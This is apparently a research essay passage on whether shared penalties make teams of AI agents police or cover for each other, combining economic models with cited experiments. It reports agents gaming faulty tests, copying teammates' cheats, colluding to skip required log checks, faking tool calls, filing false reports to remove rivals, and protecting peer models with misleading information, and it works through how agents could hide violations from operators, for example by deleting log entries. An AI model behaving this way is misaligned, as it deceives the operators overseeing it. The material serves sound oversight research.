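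The Claude agents never cheated, while agents running on the other models cheated in 45 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and on what the teammate said. The Claude agents were also the most willing to report cheating, but in a team of copies they would have the least to report. Ozer and colleagues suggest teaming agents that report readily with agents that cheat readily.

Agents also lost nothing by reporting in this experiment. They would under a shared penalty without leniency for those who report, so Claude's high reporting rates may not carry over.

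The teammate's message also changed how often some agents cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78 per cent of the time with a silent teammate, 98 per cent with a cheating one and 45 per cent with an honest one. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found an even stronger effect in 17 experiments, mostly with the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on similar problems with a faulty test, and many could read their teammates' earlier code. When they worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work.

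Objections can prevent much of this cheating if they come early enough. In one experiment, where the record didn't show whether the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 18 of 84 did. In another experiment, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 of 80 to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

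The same held in networks of 256 agents, where Vaid planted one cheat and 64 honest members. After three rounds, 30 per cent of the agents were cheating when the honest members stayed silent, and 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

Because Vaid arranged these warnings, they show what an objection can achieve but not how often agents raise one. Agents in Ozer and colleagues' teams almost never objected, which suggests that agents seldom do so unprompted. If a shared penalty got more of them to speak up before the operator accepts the work, it could prevent many violations. Even then, an objection may not be enough. In a case study by Paglieri and colleagues, cited by Vaid, agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading.

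In one of Vaid's experiments, a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had received a penalty. This line reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent, but it's unclear how much of the reduction came from the penalty and how much from the reversal. The penalty also applied only to the cheating agent, and the experiment measured whether other agents copied the cheat, not whether they policed it.

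Vaid's results also suggest that agents may learn to cheat by reading each other's cheats, a risk of mutual monitoring that the economic models leave out. In one experiment, reviewing agents rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well. Both groups ran on the same model, which cheated a third of the time when writing code even though it almost always recognised cheating when reviewing it. An operator may therefore do better to use a separate reviewer than to let all the coding agents read each other's work. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record helps.

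### Will agents pay to punish?

Posting a warning takes almost no effort, but the people in Fehr and Gächter's game paid to punish each other, which economists call costly punishment. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents write their own rules for a similar game. The agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. In each round, every player received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which grew by half and went back to the players in equal shares. A player could also spend one token to take three from another player. Every ten rounds, the agents proposed rules and voted on them.

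In 30 runs of this game and two others, no group proposed that members pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to make rules that punish their own members. But in 29 of the 30 runs, the groups adopted penalties that no member had to pay for, such as a smaller share of resources for members who contributed too little. The agents apparently expected the system to enforce these penalties, but the simulation had no mechanism for it.

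The 30 runs are weaker evidence than they appear. In the trading game, one of the three, the agents had no action for punishing anyone and voted without debate. The common-pool game eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, which made spending tokens on punishment risky.

Niranjani and colleagues also used a search program that tried many sets of rules and kept the best. The rules it found did include costly punishment. They told players to put in all 10 tokens every round and to spend one token to punish a player who put in less. Groups with these rules did better than groups that wrote their own, but it's unclear whether the threat of punishment helped, because there is nobody to punish if everyone follows the first rule. The paper reports a punishment score of zero in every run. However, some of the overall scores are slightly too low to fit that, so the agents may have punished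 each other occasionally.

When Niranjani and colleagues changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter instead of growing, groups with the rules from the search kept putting tokens in and did worse than groups with no rules. An operator that tells agents to enforce a fixed rule runs the same risk if circumstances change.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, free-ride in public goods games like this one. Better reasoning may therefore not make agents more willing to make sacrifices to police others.

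The agents in the coding team could still monitor each other. An agent that finds the disabled test can restore it without having to punish the payment agent.

### Diffusion or peer oversight?

Pavel Naumov, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, has co-written papers that reach opposite conclusions about whether having several agents that could each have prevented a violation is a defect in the team or a safeguard. All of the papers count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have prevented that outcome no matter what the others did.

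Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, use "diffusion" for any case where two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome, meaning that each could have prevented it. If the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Srinivasan and colleagues instead use the term for how agents behave in a team.

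Having more than one responsible party may not be good. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) explains why with the example of two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish, so each can blame the other. Bystanders at an emergency can likewise leave it to each other to intervene.

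Naumov and Tao prove that if agents act one after another and each knows what the others have done, the only way to avoid diffusion of responsibility is to let a single agent make the whole decision at some point. They call this an "elected dictatorship" because the earlier steps can determine which agent it will be. The safety lead in the sepsis team has a similar role, although Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't predict their results, since it concerns a different kind of diffusion.

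*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) treats having several responsible agents as a safeguard. A team has peer k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. With k = 2, a single rogue agent can't cause harm, because another agent can always stop it.

Their main example has six factories on three lakes. Each factory must dump one load of pollutant into one of two lakes, and they act in order from F1 to F6. Each lake is within reach of four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump their loads there. Three AI agents make the decisions:

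| Agent | Factories | Lakes they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Red | F1 and F4 | A or B |
| Amber | F2 and F5 | B or C |
| Green | F3 and F6 | C or A |

If the first three factories put one load in each lake, the fish are safe. Only two of the remaining factories can reach any one lake, so no lake can end up with more than three loads.

Otherwise, one lake already has two loads. Suppose F1 and F3 have both used lake A. Its fish now die only if F4 and F6 use it too. Red could send F4's load to lake B, and Green could send F6's load to lake C. Either choice saves the fish in lake A, and neither of the other lakes can reach four loads. So if the fish die, Red and Green are both responsible. Amber isn't, because its factories can't reach lake A.

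Mohsen and Naumov also prove that k-oversight never requires more than k agents if the operator can choose which agent makes which decision. In this example, one agent could decide for F1 to F3 and another for F4 to F6. Each could keep all the fish safe by sending one load to each lake.

Peer oversight guarantees that agents can prevent the harm, but they may still not do so. When Red decides where to send F4's load, it knows that Green can still save the fish, so it may leave the job to Green. In the model, agents also know everything the others have done, and checking takes no effort. However, backup gets little weight in the case against diffusing responsibility. If an agent in sole charge is mistaken or rogue, nobody else can stop it.

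Which effect matters more depends on how much less carefully each agent checks when another is checking too. Suppose an agent checking alone misses 20 per cent of violations. If two such agents made independent mistakes, only 4 per cent of violations would get past both. But if each relied on the other and missed 45 per cent, about 20 per cent would get past both (0.45²), no better than one agent alone. Two copies of the same model could do just as badly even if both checked as carefully as before, because they could miss the same violations.

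The definition suggests a narrower form of shared liability, in which the operator penalises only agents that could have prevented the violation. In the factory example, Red and Green would be penalised but Amber wouldn't. Permission to edit the payment code isn't enough to show that a coding agent could have prevented a violation, because another agent could undo its repair. The operator could instead require two colleagues to approve the code before release, so that either can block it by refusing. This only helps if they check the code before approving it.

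### Testing shared liability directly

Srinivasan, Ozer, Vaid, Niranjani and their colleagues tested whether agents check, object or pay to enforce a rule. They didn't compare a shared penalty with an individual one, so we can't tell from their experiments whether shared liability would make agents do these things more often.

A direct test would have the same agents work under no penalty, an individual penalty and a shared penalty. Researchers would plant a violation by one agent and count how often the others found it, repaired it, reported it or helped hide it. A fourth condition should have no penalty, only an instruction to check each other, because Zhou and Ackerman found that urging models to make an effort worked better than offering them an outcome they preferred.

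Ozer and colleagues' setup would need only a few changes for this test, such as lifting the ban on discussing tasks and letting agents repair each other's code. Agents posted in the chat in 6 per cent of the teams with a cheating teammate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, the test would need about 330 teams per condition. Running the original 420 teams cost about $51, so at the same price per team, all four conditions would cost about $160.

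## When do agents who share a penalty cover for each other?

Suppose the payment agent's four colleagues miss its disabled test and the faulty code goes live in the shop. A day later, one of the four notices the disabled test. The shared penalty gave this agent a reason to restore the test before the release, but now that the violation has happened, the penalty gives it a reason to keep quiet.

Say that discovery costs every member 100, and that the operator has a 20 per cent chance of finding the disabled test without help. An agent that stays silent expects to lose 0.2 × 100 = 20, while an agent that reports loses 100 for certain. It reports only if the operator offers to cut its penalty below 20. In general, if p is the chance of discovery without a report, L the full penalty and R the reduced penalty for the agent that reports, a report pays when

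R < p × L

The reduction therefore has to exceed 1 − p of the penalty, which is 80 per cent here. A heavier penalty doesn't help. With L = 200, the expected penalty for silence is 40 and the penalty for reporting without leniency is 200, so the difference doubles from 80 to 160. Better detection makes a smaller reduction sufficient. If L is 100 and the operator finds 60 per cent of violations on its own, any reduced penalty below 60 is enough.

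Under individual liability, only the payment agent has a reason to hide what happened. Its colleagues neither gain nor lose by reporting it, and under those conditions the two Claude models in Ozer and colleagues' experiment reported a cheating teammate about nine times in ten. Shared liability gives the payment agent's colleagues the same reason to hide what happened.

The agents can also gain by actively hiding the violation. If they could lower the chance of discovery from 20 to 5 per cent, for instance by deleting the log entry that records the change, each agent's expected penalty would fall by 15. The five together would therefore gain from hiding the violation if they spent less than 75 on doing so.

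Some concealment does little harm. An agent that notices the disabled test could quietly restore it, which would fix the fault and remove most of the evidence. The operator would never learn which agent disabled the test, but the shop would be safe again. If the payment agent has already sent customers' card numbers to a stranger, no agent can undo the leak, so a shared penalty is riskiest where violations are irreversible.

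### Side agreements

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyzes secret deals between a monitor and the person it monitors. The firm in its model has a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and a worker at the bottom. In one example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and the supervisor inspects a sample. The principal sees only that the parts have arrived.

If the worker can't secretly pay the supervisor, the principal can get an honest report by paying the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, so the principal can base the worker's pay on the report. But suppose secret payments are possible and an honest report would cost the worker 50. The worker would gain from paying any bribe below 50 to prevent that report, and a supervisor on a fixed wage would gain from taking it. Tirole shows that the supervisor is useless in this case,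 and the principal would do better not to hire one.

A shared penalty gives an agent a reason to stay silent, as a bribe would, but without anyone having to pay it. The agent that finds the disabled test saves 80 by not reporting it. This silence is also harder to detect than bribery or an agreed cover-up, because there is no payment for the operator to find, and no message in which the agents agree on a story.

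In Tirole's model, the principal can do better by tying the supervisor's pay to a later result that depends on the true quality of the work. An operator could likewise make the reviewer liable for failed payments in the months after the release, since keeping quiet about a fault doesn't prevent those failures. Tirole also argues that long relationships help such coalitions to form, which may be why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. This complicates the finding by Arya and colleagues that people who keep working together are better able to monitor each other, because they are also better able to cover for each other.

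Agents can also collude before they have found anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish between paying a supervisor to stop looking and agreeing to misreport what the supervisor has found. A coding agent that never opens the payment code knows of nothing to conceal there, so the operator can't catch it in a lie. An operator that punishes agents more for hiding a problem than for missing one would encourage them not to look.

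In *Moral Hazard, Collusion and Group Lending*, Laffont and Rey (2003) asked what a bank should do when its borrowers can make side agreements. Suppose effort costs a borrower 20 and raises the chance that a project succeeds from 0.4 to 0.8. Under an individual contract, the borrower has to keep 50 from a successful project for the extra 0.4 chance of success to be worth the effort. A borrower who makes the effort then keeps 40 on average, which is 20 more than the effort costs.

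If two borrowers can see each other's effort and don't collude, the bank can ask each about the other. A borrower who accuses the partner of slacking receives 6, but has to pay back 10 if the partner's project succeeds. On average, the accuser gains 2 if the partner slacked (6 − 0.4 × 10) and loses 2 if the partner worked (6 − 0.8 × 10). Both therefore tell the truth, and the bank has to leave them only the 20 that the effort costs. But if they collude, neither works and each tells the bank that the other did.

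Laffont and Rey prove that when borrowers collude perfectly, the bank can use the best possible contract without asking them for any information. The bank lets each borrower keep about 41.7 if both projects succeed, and nothing otherwise. If both work, each gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 41.7 = 26.7 on average, only 6.7 more than the effort costs, and the pair can't do better by slacking together. In *Collusion and group lending with adverse selection*, Laffont finds a similar result for a bank that can't tell good borrowers from bad, where group loans become the best of the simple contracts once borrowers can collude.

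Laffont and Rey's result supports shared penalties for outcomes that agents can't disguise, such as customers being unable to pay. The bank in their model always sees whether a project has succeeded, so the pair can't gain by hiding a failure. An operator that may never notice a disabled test is in a weaker position, because its agents can escape the penalty without keeping the rule. Even when outcomes are visible, the bank would be better off if its borrowers couldn't collude, and *Monitoring by Peers or by Delegates?* likewise finds that side agreements among jointly liable borrowers only make credit harder to get.

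### When a group enforces silence

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn studied how collective sanctions shape a group's norms. Members who share a penalty have a reason to influence each other, and they can use that influence to support the authority or resist it.

Which of these they prefer depends on how much they give up by following the rules. Suppose that each of five agents gives up 30 in effort and bonuses by following the rules, and that the operator penalises each violation separately, with an expected loss of p × L for every member. The table shows what one agent loses in three situations.

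| Expected penalty per violation | All five comply | This agent alone violates | All five violate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 40 | 200 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 30 | 5 | 25 |

At 40, every agent keeps the rules without pressure from the others. At 20, each would gain by being the only violator, but all would lose if everyone broke the rules, so they have good reason to police each other. At 5, they are all better off if everyone breaks the rules. Heckathorn (1996) calls this last pattern an "altruist's dilemma", which arises when the common good is worth less to the members than what they have to give up for it.

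If agents facing a penalty of 100 reduce the chance of discovery from 20 to 5 per cent, their expected penalty falls from 20 to 5. A group that learns to hide its violations may therefore lose interest in preventing them. Its members would then want to stop the agent that might report the violations to the operator.

In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) found that under collective sanctions, members' willingness to police others holds up surprisingly well compared with their willingness to comply themselves. Such hypocrisy can be useful, as in one of Vaid's experiments, where the model often cheated as a coder but rejected nearly every cheat as a reviewer. But if the group has turned against the operator, its members may be just as willing to pressure each other to stay silent.

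*Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms* reports computer simulations in which rewards for serving the common good sometimes led groups to enforce norms that opposed it. In those cases, the cohesion that normally helps a group cooperate could do harm, and free-riding on enforcement could be beneficial. The simulations rewarded individuals, so they support the general idea that incentives can backfire this way, but they did not test a shared penalty.

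### Two agents that stop asking for evidence

Language-model agents can start waiving a rule for each other without anyone suggesting it. Shi, Zhang and Yang showed this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), using a ten-episode game. In each episode, two agents do separate tasks, such as checking whether a short program meets its specification, and then judge each other's work. Under the rule, an agent may accept the other's work only after receiving the complete log of how it was done. But a log is thousands of characters long and each agent can send only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything.

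The reward, however, encourages agents to accept work without seeing the log. Both agents get 10 points for each verdict that correctly states whether the work was right. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *PROVE* that the work is right about 87 per cent of the time in their version, so accepting it without the log earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts were correct and write themselves a private note. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing."

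Shi and colleagues count it as collusion when both agents accept without the log. This happened at least once in 93.6 per cent of runs across ten models, but never in the first episode. The agents' notes seem to have a large influence. When a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that was still rejecting wrote a note relaxing the rule, it accepted in the next episode 97 per cent of the time, but it never did so after other notes.

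Skill at the tasks did not prevent collusion. In the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 did its own tasks best of the ten models but colluded in 82 per cent of episodes. Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14 per cent.

The two agents share their reward, since each gets the points for both verdicts. But a violation in this game usually earns both agents points, while under shared liability it would put both at risk of a loss. The game also records every verdict, so the agents have nothing to conceal. The experiment shows how easily two agents can settle into skipping a check, which is evidence about the honesty of monitors, but it doesn't test whether they would cover up a violation to escape a penalty.

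### Breaking the habit

An operator that discovers such a pair might change the incentive or replace one of the agents. Cahyono (2026) tested these responses on three models in *Sticky Collusion*. He let pairs play a version of the game until they had colluded twice, saved 15 histories per model, and then resumed each one under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents then accepted without the log.

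| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stopped, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points, with audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New partner, reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
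| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, but stopping the reward did not reliably end it. In a smaller trial with GPT-6-Luna, where the agents searched databases instead of checking programs, telling the agents that the reward had stopped almost ended the collusion. Whether collusion persists therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

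The penalty's weak effect is only limited evidence against shared liability, because the penalty was just 10 points. If the work was right 87 per cent of the time here too, an agent that accepted without the log would lose 1.3 points on average and one that rejected would gain 1.3. That 2.6-point difference may be hard to notice over four episodes. The audit message, which named the violation, worked much better for GPT-6-Luna, so an operator should at least tell its agents what a penalty is for.

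Replacing one agent ended the collusion only when there was no reward. Without the reward, the newcomer always rejected, but its partner still accepted in 56 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Collusion re-formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

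The collusion depended on the agents' memory. Deleting all of it always ended the collusion, but deleting only part of it usually didn't. DeepSeek agents kept colluding at almost the same rate after losing either their past messages or the reasons they had given for their verdicts. GPT-6-Luna agents stopped after losing only their past messages.

The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono lifted the limit on messages and planted faulty work, agents with a history of collusion read the full logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they hadn't become indifferent to bad work. If the payment agent disabled a test that no correct program could pass, it may be in a similar position, and repairing the test would do more good than penalising all five agents.

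Cahyono also ran a small experiment that comes closer to testing concealment. After the verdicts, an auditor asked each GPT-6-Luna agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and warned that the partner would lose 10 points if the answer was no. None of the 60 answers from colluding pairs was a lie, although the same agents had accepted without the log in 50 of 60 verdicts.

That is encouraging, but only the partner stood to lose points. Under shared liability, the agent that answers would lose them too. Changing the auditor's warning so that both agents lose 10 points would directly test whether a shared penalty leads agents to lie. Until somebody runs that test, the honest answers suggest that the operator could take the easy precaution of asking each agent specific questions about what happened instead of waiting for a report.

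### Training agents to insist on evidence

Luo and colleagues tried to train the habit out of Qwen3.6-27B. A verdict made with the full log earned +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. Without the log, accepting earned −1 and rejecting earned 0, whether or not the work was right. The agents kept seeing the game's original points and feedback, which still favoured accepting. The new scores affected only how training adjusted the model.

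After 192 practice runs of six episodes each, Luo and colleagues tested the model on ten full-length runs with tasks it hadn't trained on. Both agents accepted without the log in 1 per cent of episodes, compared with 65 per cent before training. The model did its own tasks about as well as before (86.5 per cent correct, compared with 87.0). When the agents could send complete logs, it accepted in 92 per cent of the cases where one arrived, the same as the untrained model, so it hadn't simply learned to reject.

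They also show why it would be a mistake to penalise only the harm. Suppose an agent without the log earns +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus an extra penalty of λ for accepting faulty work. If a share a of all work is right, accepting still pays unless

λ > (4a − 2) / (1 − a)

The extra penalty has to exceed about 11 when 87 per cent of the work is right, 36 when 95 per cent is right, and 196 when 99 per cent is right. As agents get better, unchecked approval causes less harm and becomes harder to deter. An operator that penalises the team only when faulty code gets through would face the same problem. The operator can avoid this by penalising approval without a check, if it can tell whether the check took place.

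When Luo and colleagues paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5 per cent of its verdicts. The untrained agent did so in 69 per cent, about as often as when it was paired with another untrained agent. One reliable monitor can therefore keep a bad approval from being unanimous, but it doesn't make its partner more reliable.

This training made little use of shared liability. Each verdict was scored separately, and only the messages received an average of both agents' scores. The training also relied on an automatic check that the log had arrived, which the agents couldn't control. In the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, so an operator can't rely on an agent's own account of what it has read.

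### Leniency

Firms that secretly fix prices have a reason to cover for each other, since every member of a cartel loses if competition authorities find out. The authorities' main answer is leniency, which usually spares the first firm to confess and supply evidence from the fine. Firms that confess later may get smaller reductions. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms*, MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros because it had revealed the cartel.

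Leniency can work even if confessing brings a larger penalty than everyone staying silent, because each agent risks another reporting first. Suppose the first agent to report gets a penalty of 30 instead of 100. If nobody else will report, staying silent has a lower expected penalty of 20. But if there is a chance r that another agent reports first, the expected penalty for silence is r × 100 + (1 − r) × 20, which is more than 30 once r exceeds 12.5 per cent. If an agent has four colleagues who decide independently, r passes that threshold when each has a 3.3 per cent chance of reporting.

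The same offer can also fail completely, because silence is still the best choice for an agent that is sure the others will stay silent. Five copies of one model might have reason to be sure, since whatever leads one to stay silent will probably lead the rest to do the same. Reducing the penalty below 20 would be safer, because reporting would then be the best choice no matter what the others did.

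Unlike the members of a cartel, the agents in a coding team are not all guilty. If the agent that finds the disabled test reports it and only the reporter gets immunity, three other innocent agents lose 100 each. The reporter avoids an expected loss of 20, but the expected losses of its four colleagues rise by 80 each, or 320 in total. An agent that weighs each colleague's loss at more than about 6 per cent of its own would therefore stay silent even with full immunity. Concern for colleagues can thus keep an agent from reporting a violation, though it might also keep the agent from committing one. The agents in Okada and colleagues' experiment gave their partner's outcome an average weight of 21 per cent.

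The operator can remove this obstacle by returning to individual liability as soon as it receives a confirmed report. The offender then pays 100 and the other four pay nothing. A report saves the reporter and its three innocent colleagues 20 each and costs the offender another 80, so reporting is worthwhile for any agent that cares more about itself than about each of the others. The operator gives up little, because it needed the shared penalty to identify the culprit, and the report has done that. Members of an English tithing could similarly escape the fine by handing over the suspect.

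But if a report after the release clears everyone else, the agents have less reason to read the payment code beforehand. The operator could preserve some of that incentive by reducing the innocent members' penalty to 15 instead of zero once the code is live. However, this brings back much of the original problem, because the reporter and its three innocent colleagues would save only 5 each. An agent that weights its colleagues' losses at more than about 8 per cent would stay silent again.

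### Building it for agents, and abusing it

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* proposes giving immunity to the first agent that hands over the relevant logs, and smaller penalty reductions to agents that report later. It also suggests whistleblower agents rewarded for finding violations, some of which would only observe and take no part in the work. If the operator exempted these observers from the shared penalty, they would lose nothing by reporting, but they would be doing the policing that shared liability was supposed to make the team do.

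Some agents may have nothing to confess as far as they can tell. The agents in Shi and colleagues' game often wrote that a summary was good enough, and immunity is no use to an agent that doesn't regard its conduct as a violation. Leniency also requires the operator to verify what it hears. That is easy for a disabled test, which an agent can point to, and much harder if the report is a general claim that two colleagues seem to be coordinating. (Agents may also make false accusations to get the reward, which is a separate problem.)

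Full immunity for an offender that confesses would invite staged violations. Suppose disabling the test earns the payment agent a bonus of 15. It could disable the test, keep the bonus and then report itself before anyone else did. To prevent this, the penalty after a confession has to be more than the gain from the violation. It also has to be less than the expected cost of silence, or the offender won't confess. With g as the gain, that means

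g < R < p × L

Here, the operator could choose any penalty between 15 and 20. If the gain is larger than p × L, no penalty satisfies both conditions. In that case, the violation is worth committing even without leniency, so the operator has to improve its detection or raise the full penalty.

Rewards for reporting others also give agents a way to collude. Two agents could take turns, with one committing a violation and the other collecting the reward, a danger that *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* also raises. If the violation earns the pair 30 and the offender pays a penalty of 100, they profit from any reward above 70. The reward therefore has to stay below the offender's penalty minus the pair's gain from the violation. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, the informer collected the other members' deposits. A group that could secretly return the money afterwards would have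 lost nothing by reporting itself.

Colleagues may also retaliate against an informer. For agents that set prices, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* describes a proposal by Banerjee to protect the first agent to leave a cartel by cutting its price. If the others punish that agent by cutting their own prices, the platform compensates it for the lost revenue. In theory, the promise alone makes the agents race to defect, so the platform never has to pay.

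All of these schemes become easier as p rises, because a smaller reduction is then enough to make a report worthwhile. *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (Oxford Engineering, 2026) describes one way to raise p. Researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise collusion from the models' internal activity, and combined the signals from several agents. In one test, a game of blackjack, an agent counted cards and secretly tipped off a teammate through ordinary table talk. The best classifiers for four families of models separated the colluding games from the honest ones almost perfectly, while a language model that read the same conversation couldn't tell them apart.

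The method needs access to the models' internal activity, which an operator may not have if it rents its agents from a developer. It was also less reliable in other kinds of scenario. These tests involved agents that were actively working together, whereas the four coding agents could each decide to say nothing about the disabled test without exchanging messages.

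## Can one agent's judgement of another be trusted?

Leniency may get an agent to report a colleague, but the operator still has to decide whether to believe the report. An agent can lie to get rid of a competitor or to shield a peer, or it can make an honest mistake.

### Reports as weapons

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt simulated three settings in which language-model agents competed for 15 rounds. In one, 16 to 64 marketing agents wrote social media posts about their products, and simulated users voted for the posts they liked best. In another, pairs of chatbots answered the same request and users picked the better answer. In the third, 4 to 20 fishing agents shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse if they caught too much. Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and any agent could report another for breaking them.

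Half of the agents were misaligned. In some runs, Ye and Steinhardt made them misaligned by further training a model on bad medical advice and insecure code, which earlier research had found to make models behave badly in unrelated tasks too. In other runs, they told the model to win at all costs, and sometimes also hinted that it should misuse the reports or openly told it to.

The simplest rule removed every agent that anyone reported. Under this rule, the agents with the bad training lied often in the marketing and chatbot settings, and it removed good agents there nearly as fast as bad ones. Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse the reports. In their written reasoning, some of them described reporting as a way to eliminate competitors.

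In the fishing setting, the same agents' reports were mostly true. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what an agent gains from a report. A marketing agent can win votes by getting any competitor removed, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most from removing one that overfishes, because overfishing reduces everyone's catch. Agents that had merely been told to win by any means reported others whether or not they overfished, and their false reports eliminated most of the agents within three rounds.

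The rule penalised each agent separately, so the experiment is evidence about the honesty of reports and doesn't test shared liability.

### A reliability score

Ye and Steinhardt then had a very small language model check each report, and removed the accused agent only if the check confirmed a violation. This worked better in almost all 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent, but agents could still file false reports without penalty. Removing any agent whose report failed the check fixed this, but it also meant removing good agents, which sometimes make honest mistakes.

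The most dependable rule keeps a reliability score for each agent. After v confirmed reports and f false ones, the score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × f × (f + 1) / 2)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. One false report lowers it to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/6. To get back to 2/3, the agent needs 6 confirmed reports after one false report, or 18 in total after two.

When an agent reports another, the reporter's score is added to the suspicion against the accused. The small model checks the accused only once the suspicion reaches 2/3. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, but it takes four reports from agents with a score of 1/6.

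The penalty grows with each false report so that agents can't offset many false reports with true ones. Suppose an agent files 300 reports and wants to keep its score at 2/3 or higher. If a false report counted as much as a true one, 100 of the reports could be false. If each false report counted three times as much, 42 could be false. With the growing penalty, the limit is 9.

The table compares the rules for the agents with the bad training. A value of 1 means a rule was no better than removing agents at random, and higher values mean it removed more violators for each innocent agent removed.

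| Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check, then remove the accused if guilty | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Same, but remove the reporter if the report is false | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score, equal weights | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, growing penalty | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The score with the growing penalty came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. But when the agents had open instructions to abuse the reports, it did much worse than removing false reporters (1.83 compared with 6.83 in the chatbot setting). A low score makes an agent's accusations harmless, but the agent keeps its place until someone else reports it.

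The score also has weaknesses that the simulations hardly tested. It tracks each agent separately, and the calculation about 300 reports doesn't cover agents that coordinate their accusations, although a few misaligned agents tried to recruit others to report a competitor. The small model that does the checking might be easy to deceive. Because a newcomer starts at 2/3, an agent with a score of 1/6 would gain by coming back under a new name.

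### What a shared penalty would change

The agents in these simulations could gain from a competitor's removal, and in most versions they couldn't be removed for making a false report. Suppose a coding agent is paid per task and would gain 20 by taking over the work of a colleague who was removed. With individual liability, it gains 20 whenever the operator believes its report, whether or not the report is true. If the operator instead penalises each of the five agents 100 for a confirmed violation, a successful lie leaves the accuser 80 worse off.

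A true report is almost as unattractive. The accuser gains 20 and is penalised 100, as with a false report, but no longer risks the operator discovering the violation anyway. If that risk is 20 per cent, removing it is worth 20, so the accuser is 60 worse off. A shared penalty would therefore discourage both true and false reports against colleagues.

The difference between the two lets the operator set a bonus that rewards true reports but not lies. With a bonus of 70 for a confirmed report, the accuser would gain 10 from a true report and still lose 10 from a successful lie. In general, the range of bonuses that reward only the truth is as wide as the expected penalty for staying silent, p × L, so no such bonus exists if the operator never finds violations without help.

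It also disappears if the operator spares the innocent members after a confirmed report, because a member that lies successfully is then not penalised. The culprit has the most to gain, since it can escape its own penalty by blaming another member. An operator that wants to be lenient in this way needs a reliable way to check who did what.

Shared liability would probably shift false reports from colleagues to rivals. If two teams of five coding agents compete for the same jobs, a member of one can accuse the other without risking a shared penalty. If the operator believes the report, it penalises all five competitors. The accuser's four colleagues also gain, so they have no reason to object and some reason to confirm the story. To counter this, the operator could lower a whole team's reliability score when one member files a false report. The other members would then want to stop false accusations,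 but they might also hold back true ones that are hard to prove.

Agents can also lie for one another, even when they face no penalty themselves. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, all eight models tested acted to protect another model without being told to, sometimes by giving misleading information.

### Asking agents about each other

An operator can ask every agent about the others and compare the answers, instead of waiting for reports. Economists call this cross-reporting. If two agents know the same facts and give different answers, at least one is lying, and the operator can penalise both. Each agent then does best by telling the truth if it expects the other to do so.

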